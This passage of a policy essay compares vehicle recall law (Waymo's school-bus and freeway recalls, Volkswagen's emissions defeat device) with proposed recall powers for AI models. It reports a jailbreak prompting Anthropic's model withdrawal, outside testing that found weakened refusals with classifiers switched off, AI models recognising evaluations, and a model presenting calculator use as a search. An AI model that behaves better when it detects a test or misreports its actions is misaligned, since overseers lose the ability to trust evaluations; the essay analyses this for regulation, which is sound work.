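But the same convenience makes it easier to hide a defect. A company has to tell owners why they need to visit a workshop, but if it can replace the software overnight, it could repair a dangerous fault and describe the update as a performance improvement. NHTSA would then have no report showing how long the fault had lasted or whether the repair was adequate, and other manufacturers with similar software would get no warning. Raviv advises companies to treat doubtful cases as recalls, since regulators may later reject the label "update". Even so, a company can usually argue that the old software was already reasonably safe.

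### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school bus problem to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes register itself as an obstacle to the bus and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The features predated the release but became dangerous around school buses only with the new prediction method. To foresee the problem, an engineer assessing the release would have had to notice a connection between two parts of the software that did different jobs.

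Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars going round a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October the company decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule, and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

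At that point Waymo had repaired the software but had not filed a recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, had sent a letter listing 19 incidents. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed its report on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car got the fix.

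Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions. It sent no owner letters because it owned every car. There was nothing left to install, but the recall was still useful because it put the date of the faulty release, the cause of the defect and the sequence of decisions on the public record. Most of what outsiders know about the defect comes from the recall filing.

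The incidents continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district had told NHTSA of five more in November, though Waymo was still installing the fix for part of that month. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and it again asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon hours when pupils rode the buses. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

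On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so opening the query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and has "received no citations since March".

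The timing of the incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the periods before and after the fix differ so much in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents by that day, 40 before the fix was complete and 60 after, the rate would have fallen by almost three quarters, from about 4.4 incidents a week to 1.2. Adjusting for any growth in the fleet would make the improvement larger, and adjusting for school holidays would make it smaller. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

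Waymo's figure could miss incidents, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it and someone decides to issue one. Even a large fall in the rate would not show what caused the remaining incidents. Waymo may have repaired the fault it described in December and missed another with the same result.

Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the recall, so its completion rate was 100% from the start. A rate that high would be very good in a workshop recall, where the main worry is usually that owners will not bring their cars in. Regulators learn very little from it in a virtual recall, because they need to know whether the dangerous behaviour has stopped.

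### Restricting use until a remedy is ready

Smith pointed out in 2014 that remote updates would force manufacturers to make some decisions in seconds that used to take weeks. A company may have to decide whether to disable a faulty feature, limit it or leave it on until a fix is ready, and how much to test the fix. He mentions the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning that software meant to solve one problem can introduce another.

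Waymo has chosen several times to limit what its cars do. In the spring of 2026, it found that they could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on the service and updated the cars' maps, according to a letter from NHTSA. The agency also told Waymo that it still had to describe the final remedy.

Waymo took similar steps over roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's chronology. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began installing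 new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June.

The restriction lost Waymo business, but it clearly worked without testing, because a car that stays off freeways cannot drive into freeway roadworks. Only tests could show whether the new software worked. In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one was filmed trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from California freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents near Burlingame had caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted its freeway service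 in other states too. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until the company corrects the problems.

Waymo then filed two more recalls and announced them on 20 November. One covers closed freeway lanes and the other covers intersections where someone directs traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure matches the June recall and is probably out of date. The remedy for closed lanes was still in development.

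The November incidents could mean that the June remedy failed, or that the cars met a kind of closure the remedy was not designed for. California did not have to determine which was true before acting on the repeated incursions, because it controls Waymo's permission to drive in the state. NHTSA's recall powers, however, depend on identifying a defect.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

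In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every operating system and browser (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*). The company gave it only to selected organisations, many of which run critical infrastructure.

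On 9 June the company released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 again went to selected organisations, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with additional safeguards that blocked certain requests or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer in the world because it had no reliable way to tell who was a foreign national. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that with reliable nationality checks, Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans. Its business customers and the cloud companies that host its models would have had to run the same checks.

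Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company objected that the risks were no different from those of other models already on the market. It also disputed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the directive.

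The models were still withdrawn when Forrest wrote on 30 June. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The suspension lasted 19 days.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies as entities, called the directive "baffling". The administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it was cutting off close allies, some of which already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, accepted that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls but saw the directive as a serious escalation in political control over computing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign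 technology "can be unplugged overnight".

The case for the directive begins with Anthropic's own warnings. If Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell without safeguards, then the safeguards made Fable 5 acceptable, and a way round them would remove the reason for allowing its sale. A government that waited for a major cyberattack would act too late. Amodei himself had called for mandatory outside testing of cybersecurity risks two days earlier. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said Amodei's "fear mongering" had brought the episode about, though that criticises Amodei more than it defends the government.

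This case depends on what the bypass made possible. A fast shutdown was reasonable if the bypass gave ordinary users most of Mythos 5's ability to attack computer systems. If it took skill and patience to use and produced little that other models could not, the shutdown removed a useful product and hardly any danger. The wording of the order also fits the case badly, since an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Someone defending the order could answer that foreign intelligence services were the main worry and that export control was the fastest tool available.

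### The withdrawal compared with a vehicle recall

On the day it arrived, the directive took a product out of use worldwide, which no vehicle recall could do. But it lacked most of the procedure that makes it possible to check a recall.

| | Vehicle recall | Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Failure to meet a safety standard, or an unreasonable risk to safety | National security, under export-control law |
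| Evidence | A published report on the defect, its cause and the company's decisions | An alleged bypass, known mainly from Anthropic and the press |
| Notice | Publication by NHTSA and letters to owners | Almost no warning to customers |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Suspension for foreign nationals, which became suspension for everyone |
| Appeal | A chance to present a case, then federal court | Very limited court review |
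| Check of the remedy | Progress reports for about five years, and recall queries | No standard public procedure |

Some secrecy was unavoidable. NHTSA can publish how a car passes a school bus without helping anyone do harm, but publishing the details of a working bypass would spread it. The government could still have asked a few independent experts to examine the evidence in confidence and state publicly whether the bypass was as serious as it believed. This would have tested Anthropic's claim that other models carried the same risk. If the claim was right, a consistent regulator would have had to act against those models too or leave Fable 5 alone.

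The lack of an appeal is harder to justify. In 2018, Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic would probably have had to ask the Commerce Department to reconsider or bring a constitutional claim. A carmaker that disputes a recall order, by contrast, can make the government prove its case to a judge.

The practical damage in June was probably small, because few businesses had built anything important on models that were three days old. Forrester makes this point and adds that the next suspension may happen after companies have begun to depend on a model. It advises them to test fallback models beforehand, list every program that depends on a particular model and ask their software suppliers to do the same. A supplier may be legally unable to warn them.

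### Existing and proposed powers

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Forrest notes that the benchmarks for choosing which models qualify may be classified. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and it applies before release, so it contains nothing like a recall. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, quoted in Just Security, thought that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it was not binding. Lawfare argues that the order and the later interventions together amount to a licensing system in practice.

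A presidential memorandum of 5 June would complicate any recall of a model that the military uses. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A provider that found a dangerous fault in such a model might need permission to roll it back. Just Security observes that a week later the government made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to stop companies from doing to the United States.

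Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three broader proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

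Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This rule would have given the company the hearing it did not get in June. But the standard is much harder to meet than the "unreasonable risk" in vehicle law. A chatbot that encouraged people to stop taking their medicine would not meet it, and neither would the way Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

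The European Union already has a recall power on paper. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct, disable or withdraw it if the provider has reason to think it breaks the rules. The Act defines recall to include disabling a system in use, so Europe has avoided the argument over whether a recall requires returning the product to its maker.

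### What an AI recall law would need

An AI recall law could keep both parts of the vehicle test. A model would be defective if it fell below a fixed safety minimum, such as a required rate of refusing dangerous requests, or if it posed an unreasonable risk that no minimum covered. The second part would need more detail than it has for cars. A fault that produces dangerous advice once in a million conversations would do so 500 times a week on a service with 500 million weekly conversations, so under the 1975 court's test almost any fault in a popular chatbot would count as a defect. Regulators would have to consider how harmful each case is and how often people would have received dangerous advice from other sources.

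Jailbreaks need their own recall rule. Forrester points out that they are always possible, so if the existence of one were enough to require a recall, every model would be under permanent recall. It would be better to base recalls on how much skill the method takes, how easily it spreads, what it lets people do that they could not do otherwise, and whether the provider can block it. A method that anyone could copy from a web forum to get expert help with a cyberattack would justify a recall, but one that took a specialist several hours and produced information from a textbook would not.

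The reporting deadline should not depend entirely on when a company decides to issue a recall. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to send out its hotfix but did not decide on a recall until 2 December, 33 days later, and the five-day reporting period in vehicle law runs from the recall decision. An AI law could instead require a company to report what it changed and why within a few days of beginning to release an urgent safety fix. If the company believed the fix was only an improvement, it would have to say so in writing, and the regulator could disagree.

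Notice matters more when a provider corrects an AI model than in a virtual recall of a car. Once a car has new braking software, the old software can no longer hurt anyone, but a chatbot's bad answers remain in circulation after the model is corrected. Someone may still be following its advice about a medicine, and a company may be running insecure code that it wrote. For them, the letter that Smith finds slightly anachronistic would be the useful part of the recall. The provider should publicly identify the affected versions and dates, and contact users directly when its records show that they probably received a harmful answer. It would also have to tell businesses that use the model in their own products, since those businesses' customers may not know which model they are using.

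A recall has to reach every company that serves the model. Amazon's Bedrock was still listing Claude 3 Haiku months after Anthropic retired it. If Anthropic had retired it because of a safety defect, and a recall order had covered only Anthropic's servers, customers could have kept using the defective version through Amazon. A recall cannot reach published weights, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

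A regulator facing an urgent danger cannot wait for a full hearing, but a company should not lose its main product indefinitely because of an untested claim. One solution would be a temporary order that takes effect at once and expires after, say, ten days unless a court or an independent panel confirms it. The court or panel could review sensitive evidence in private. Under this rule, the government would have had to justify its suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 22 June, instead of keeping it in force for 19 days. The regulator should also have to consider a narrower measure first, such as turning off the feature that causes the danger.

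After the remedy, the provider's progress reports should give the number of incidents and the amount of use for each version. Almost every customer of a hosted model gets the repaired version, so a completion rate would be even less informative than it was for Waymo. Someone outside the provider should test the repair with new examples of the fault, in case it fixed only the known ones. The regulator would also need a power to reopen the matter, like the recall query.

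### When rollback is unsafe

Restoring the previous version is often the quickest remedy, and it worked for GPT-4o because the earlier version was acceptable. Waymo could also have done this to fix its school bus problem, since the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August. It wrote a hotfix instead, probably because restoring the older software would have removed every other improvement made since then, including any that prevented crashes.

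An AI provider can face the same problem. Suppose a new version gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of every million conversations. The old version does so in only five, but criminals exploit a known security weakness in it in another 50, with harm of similar severity. Rolling back would raise the total from 20 to 55, while keeping the new version and sending medical questions to a more cautious model might reduce it to eight. Providers should therefore compare these options before a rollback, using the old version's current risks. Its original safety report may be out of date because attackers have had longer to study that version.

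The comparison can be quick if the provider lists the known faults in each earlier version and marks the versions it replaced for safety reasons. Engineers on duty can then see at once which versions they must not restore.

Sometimes the old version is no longer available. A provider that retires a model may keep the weights but reassign the servers, delete the old system prompt and stop maintaining the software that ran it. Restoring only the weights would then require a new assessment. Customers may also have rewritten their programs for the new version, and those programs could fail on the old one. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a version of GPT-4o that it had replaced days before. Restoring one from a year earlier could take much longer.

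A recall law could require providers to keep the last fully assessed version ready to run, with its prompt, classifiers and tools, until its replacement has been in general use for a set period. This would be expensive for a large model, mainly because the provider would need enough computing capacity to switch all its users back. The provider could reduce the cost by reusing the servers that run the faulty version, but the rollback would then be slower. Regular rehearsals would show how long the switch takes in practice.

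If no earlier version is safe, the provider has to limit the model's use or withdraw it. Waymo's freeway restrictions are a good precedent for limiting use. A provider could turn off web access, stop the model from carrying out long tasks unsupervised, or block one subject while leaving the rest of the service running. Such limits are less certain to work for a chatbot than for a car, because a blocked subject is harder to identify than a freeway. A user can, for example, disguise a medical question as fiction.

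Full withdrawal can also hurt people. A hospital might use the model to check prescriptions, and a power company might use it to find security flaws before attackers do. For uses like these, the law could let the regulator grant short exemptions to named organisations that have extra safeguards and no adequate substitute. The organisations would have to apply in advance, since nobody would have time to check which requests were genuine on the day of a withdrawal.

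## Where vehicles and AI models differ

The same AI model can check prescriptions for a hospital and look for security flaws for a power company, so both could need an exemption if the model is withdrawn. Vehicle regulators have never dealt with a product this general, so their mechanisms may rest on assumptions that do not hold for AI.

### The bounded task

A car carries people and goods along roads, and an automated driving system does this only within its operational design domain, which might be motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. If the company wants the system to drive in snow, that clearly goes beyond the approval. An obvious yardstick for the system is how well a competent human drives on the same roads.

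A general-purpose model has neither an approved domain of use nor a human benchmark. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that nobody can readily predict the uses of a frontier model before its development, and that some may stay unknown for a while afterwards. If people start asking a chatbot to interpret their blood tests, nobody can say whether it has left its approved domain, because nobody defined one. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for an updated model to still conform to what was approved. This weakens re-approval triggers most, since they compare a new version with an approved one. It also weakens pre-approved change plans, whose tests cover only the uses that someone thought to list. Monitoring lacks a benchmark because no human does everything a chatbot does.

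The best way to define conformity for an AI model is to approve specific claims about it. One claim might be that the model refuses at least 98% of the requests in a certain safety test, and another that it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. An update conforms if every claim still holds. This definition is clear but narrow, since it covers only the listed claims, and a list written in early 2025 might well have left out flattery. Conformity is easier to assess for products built on a model. A program that only checks prescriptions, for example, has a limited task, and its performance can be compared with a pharmacist's.

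Vehicle regulation also has unresolved problems of its own. The International Transport Forum says that governments developed one set of rules for vehicles and another for drivers, and that neither suits software that does the driving. It also sees practical problems in certifying automated vehicles by simply comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. If human drivers kill 100 people in a city, including 10 cyclists, and an automated fleet would kill 60, including 20 cyclists, the fleet is safer on average but twice as dangerous to cyclists. The Forum wants regulators to compare like with like and to consider who bears the risk. AI regulators would need to do the same for each important group of users and each important use.

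### Diffuse and deliberate harm

Vehicle crashes are local and hard to miss, but harm from an AI model can be spread so thinly that nobody reports it. If a chatbot's slightly bad pension advice costs ten million people $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but no single user has much reason to complain. Without incident reports, nobody would start a recall.

A regulator could find this fault by grading answers instead of waiting for victims to report it. Experts could check a random sample of 1,000 answers about pensions, and a common error would show up many times. Sampling works well for frequent, minor faults, which incident reports miss. It does little to detect harm that is both rare and delayed, for which the low detection rates of AI monitoring remain a serious problem.

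Deliberate harm is a bigger difference. Vehicle authorities do not refuse to approve a car because someone could use it as a weapon; they leave that to the criminal law. For an AI model, a large part of the safety case is how the model responds to people who want to cause harm. These people adapt, and unlike a brake, a model's safeguards can become more likely to fail because someone has posted a way around them online. The approval can therefore go out of date while the model stays the same, and a trigger based only on changes to the model would miss this.

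Vehicle regulators have faced this problem in cybersecurity. The UN cybersecurity regulation that WP.29 adopted alongside Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to monitor for new attacks on cars already in use. An AI rule could require providers to keep testing their safeguards after release by trying to break them, and to let outsiders do the same.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what outsiders can find if they have enough access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested several configurations of the same OpenAI model, including one in which OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. An early variant in this configuration rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same configuration. With its full production safeguards, the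 new model refused every time.

A tester with ordinary access would not have noticed that one of the two layers of protection had almost gone. Similarly, a car with two brake circuits stops normally after one fails, until the other fails too. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. To find such failures, testers need to be able to switch off safeguards one at a time, which members of the public cannot do.

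### Hosted and open-weight models

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from its own servers at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But outsiders can examine only the model's answers, whereas NHTSA can buy a car and take it apart, and crash investigators usually have the wreck.

This weakens version identifiers, because nobody outside the provider can check which model a name refers to. It also weakens recalls, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault once the provider has replaced the faulty version. Abraham and Bucknall could recover companies' old documentation from the Internet Archive, but there is no such archive of hosted models. Even users who request an old version by name may get a different one. Groq, for example, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

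The most practical answer would be to require providers to store every released version, along with its prompt, classifiers and settings, and to let accredited investigators run it on the provider's premises. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Running it again would cost far more, but investigators would need to do that only occasionally. Keeping the copies on the provider's premises also avoids creating new places from which someone could steal them.

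Open-weight models have the opposite problem.

| | Car | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders examine a copy? | Yes, by buying one | No | Yes, by downloading one |
| Who can change it after release? | Mainly the manufacturer | The provider | Anyone with a copy |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Partly, through updates and repairs | Yes, from its own servers | No |

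Version identifiers work better for published model weights than for cars because anyone can hash the file. Recalls do not work at all for published weights, and monitoring mostly fails because the developer may never see how people use their copies. A re-approval trigger can apply to a company that openly releases a modified model, but it can hardly apply to someone who modifies one privately. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work.

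The regulator therefore has to do most of its work before the weights are public. The developer should assume that someone will train the safeguards out, and should test the model without them. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards and that OpenAI did not release. An open-weight model should be judged by that kind of version, because others can make it themselves. If that version is too dangerous, the developer should not publish the weights.

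After a model is published, a regulator can still order hosting companies to stop serving it if it is faulty. This would protect many ordinary users from bad medical advice, for instance, but it would not stop a criminal who runs a copy on private computers.

### Risks before release

Vehicle safety rules mostly begin when a company sells a car or drives it on a public road. A prototype on a test track endangers few people apart from its crew, but an AI model can cause serious harm before any customer has used it. A thief could copy the weights, or the company's staff could give the model access to important systems that it then damages. All five mechanisms start too late to cover these harms if "in use" means in use by the public.

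OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When employees start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and at public release it adds protections against large-scale misuse. OpenAI chose both the stages and the controls itself.

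A model in internal use can also help build its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how one model could help researchers find a more efficient design for the next. The next model might then need so little computing power that it falls below a legal threshold, even though it is more capable than its predecessor.

The vehicle mechanisms could apply earlier if a model's first use outside its training team counted as a release. The company would then give each internal version an identifier, and would need a new assessment before letting more employees use it or giving it access to more systems. Part of this is already technically possible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how researchers used 120,000 records of employees working with GPT-5.4 coding agents to forecast how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.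 The legal side is harder because a product regulator normally has no authority over something that isn't sold.

### The cost of delay

The United States lets carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards, but they need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a car. They apply for a new certificate each model year for each group of similar vehicles, which suits an industry that brings out new models once a year.

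OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) 34 days later on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days later on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 22 days later on 17 November. Because these documents cover different members of a model family, the fairest comparison is between the two Astra models in the first and last documents, which were published 75 days apart. These intervals don't account for changes to prompts and classifiers between releases.

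SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which one team looked at one kind of risk, took 18 days from first access to final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The 30-day federal examination in the June 2026 executive order would be longer than two of the three gaps. If reviewers can examine several models at once, each release would come 30 days later, but OpenAI could still release just as many. Queues form when there are too few reviewers, and vehicle authorities deal with that partly by using outside testing laboratories.

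Some people can also use a model while it is under review. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. But if an update fixes a flaw that affects everybody, a limited preview leaves most users without the fix.

For an urgent fix, the regulator has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of releasing a bad fix. Releasing before the review is better if

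$$hT > qfR$$

Here $h$ is the number of harmful incidents the fix would prevent each day, and $T$ is the length of the review in days. The chance that the fix is faulty is $q$, $f$ is the number of extra incidents a faulty fix would cause each day, and $R$ is the number of days the company would need to notice and undo it.

If a fix would prevent 100 incidents a day, delaying it for an 18-day review would allow 1,800 incidents. If the fix has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 extra incidents a day, and the company would undo it within five days, releasing it immediately would cause an average of 250 extra incidents, so the company should release it. But if a faulty fix would go unnoticed for a year, the average would rise to 18,250, and the company should wait. How fast a company can safely release fixes therefore depends heavily on how well it monitors them. This calculation treats all incidents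 as equally bad, so companies shouldn't rely on it where a single failure could be catastrophic.

This argument assumes the update is a fix. In 2014 Volkswagen told regulators and customers that a software update would improve its diesel cars. The update also made the cars better at detecting emissions tests.

### Recognising a test

The ability to recognise a test looks like a problem unique to AI. In 2025, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. In 48%, its written reasoning dealt with how the task would be graded. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in these tests than it would in use.

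*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's system card, repeats the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the older GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that more often recognises a test can get the same score while behaving worse elsewhere. That is possible, but the scores alone don't show it. Apollo found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned being tested, but attributed the overall pattern to differences between the test environments. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, though the result may still be accurate.

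Carmakers have faced the same suspicion, and in Volkswagen's case it was correct. According to the statement of facts in the company's 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following published patterns of speed and acceleration. The engineers wrote software that recognised these patterns and switched the emissions controls to a cleaner mode. On the road, the controls reduced emissions much less. Some employees objected, and a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught.

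The software sometimes made mistakes. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the hardware. They added a check of the steering wheel, because nobody turns it when a car is being tested on rollers. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and installed it in older ones during maintenance, in the 2014 update that it presented as an improvement.

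Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagen diesels of the affected kind, and they emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The study did not identify the cause.

Finding the cause took almost another year and a half. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In March 2015 the Californian regulator approved another group of diesels, a day after Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, gave it false assurances about them. The regulators put much more pressure on Volkswagen when they threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an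 employee ignored instructions and told the Californian regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September Volkswagen admitted to the software behind this difference, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with the software in the United States. The Justice Department's page on the criminal case, *US v Volkswagen 16 CR 20394*, lists a $2.8 billion penalty, three years' probation and an independent monitor for the company.

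Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. A week after its public notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it might also test cars under other conditions likely to occur in normal driving. The European Union was already working on road tests and made them part of type approval for new car types from September 2017. In these tests, a car drives in ordinary traffic with measuring equipment attached to its exhaust. Since traffic and weather vary, the EU at first allowed diesel cars up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Its 2018 regulation on type approval also requires national authorities to check vehicles already on the market, with at least one test a year for every 40,000 new registrations.

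The nearest AI equivalent of a road test is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying information and the old model's answer from each. The new model then writes its own answer. Graders count how often it misbehaves to forecast its behavior after release, when OpenAI can check whether the forecast was right.

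OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classed real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and simulated traffic 5.1% of the time, but some traditional tests almost 100% of the time. If a model with the same classification rates misbehaved in 2% of the conversations it classed as real use and in none it classed as tests, its true misbehaviour rate in real traffic would be 1.89%. The simulation would show a rate of 1.90%, while those traditional tests would show almost no misbehaviour.

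OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations. Half of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, although the worst errors were much larger. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the change was large. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts gave the correct prediction in seven, though 13 cases is a small sample. The method also found a new form of cheating, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

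OpenAI does not expect simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it could easily miss a model helping someone commit a rare but terrible crime. Old conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use a new feature. For agents, the simulation has to imitate the tools as well. OpenAI used another model to do this, and at first a program could usually tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Once the simulating model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, the program did little better than chance.

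For a regulator, the main weakness is that OpenAI runs the test on itself. Outsiders with a car ran the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. OpenAI tried a substitute that outsiders could use, 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat. The resulting forecasts were less accurate but still useful, off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator could do better by collecting its own conversations from volunteers, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. It should also send them through ordinary accounts, since a provider that recognised the regulator's account could serve it a better-behaved version of the model.

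A regulator could also copy the European allowance for road tests, for example by requiring the rate of each important kind of misbehaviour in real use to stay below twice the rate in the company's final test. Given the size of OpenAI's errors, an honest company would sometimes exceed this limit, so exceeding it should lead to an investigation, not an automatic fine.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no incriminating email and no employee who can explain what happened. American emissions law offers a partial solution, because it defines a "defeat device" largely by what the device does. A component can qualify if it makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving and the manufacturer cannot justify this, for instance as protection against an accident.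 An AI rule could likewise apply to any large gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, whatever the developer intended.

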